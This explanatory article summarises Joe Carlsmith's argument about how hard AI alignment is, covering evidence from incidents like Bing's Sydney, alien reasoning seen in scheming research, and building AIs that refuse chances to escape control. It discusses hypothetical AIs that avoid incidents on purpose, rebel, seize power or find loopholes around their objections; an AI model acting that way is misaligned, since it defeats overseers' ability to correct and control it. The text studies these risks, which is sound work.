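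Carlsmith complains that people who worry about alignment often count the bad cases and ignore the good ones. They cite the strange and hostile behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, as a sign that alignment is hard, but they don't treat the shortage of similar incidents as a sign that it is easy. Probability supports him. If a serious incident in a given year has a probability of 0.9 when alignment is hard and 0.5 when it is easy, a year with an incident multiplies the odds that alignment is hard by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and a quiet year multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. Both kinds of year are evidence, and in this example the quiet year is the stronger evidence. It would be weaker if a dangerous AI were likely to avoid incidents on purpose, because a quiet year would then be nearly as probable either way.

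He doesn't claim that the models think as we do. Some of the private reasoning that Apollo Research and OpenAI published from their work on scheming struck him as the product of a "strange, alien mind", and he thinks it plausible that more powerful systems will be just as strange or stranger. He doubts that this must be fatal. Image classifiers make some mistakes that no human would, and people can exploit them with specially altered pictures, but they are still reliable enough for many uses. A model with odd motives might likewise refuse every chance to seize power, even if its reasons were not ours.

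This depends on what designers ask of the AI. Carlsmith accepts the old argument that slightly wrong values would produce a worthless future if something very powerful pursued them without limit. He proposes building AIs that follow instructions and reject opportunities to escape control, rather than one that people would have to trust with the whole future. Whether such an AI rebels depends on its long-term aims, but also on how content it is with its best option that involves no rebellion, how strongly it objects to the means of rebelling, and how much it fears failing. An AI could know a great deal about human values, share only some of them, and still be safe if these other factors weigh heavily enough against rebellion.

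The weakness of relying on an AI's objections to particular actions is that they can leave gaps. An AI with some ambitious aim may look for the nearest route that none of its objections covers, much as Muehlhauser and Helm expected a superoptimizer to get round a rule. Carlsmith acknowledges this, and also that strange motives are harder to predict in new situations. He was about to take a job at Anthropic when he published the essay, though he spoke only for himself. He thought it "extremely dangerous" to rely on machines smarter than people to turn down power because of motives that people don't understand. If people have to rely on the first such machines in this way, he wants them to use the machines' help to move quickly to a safer arrangement.
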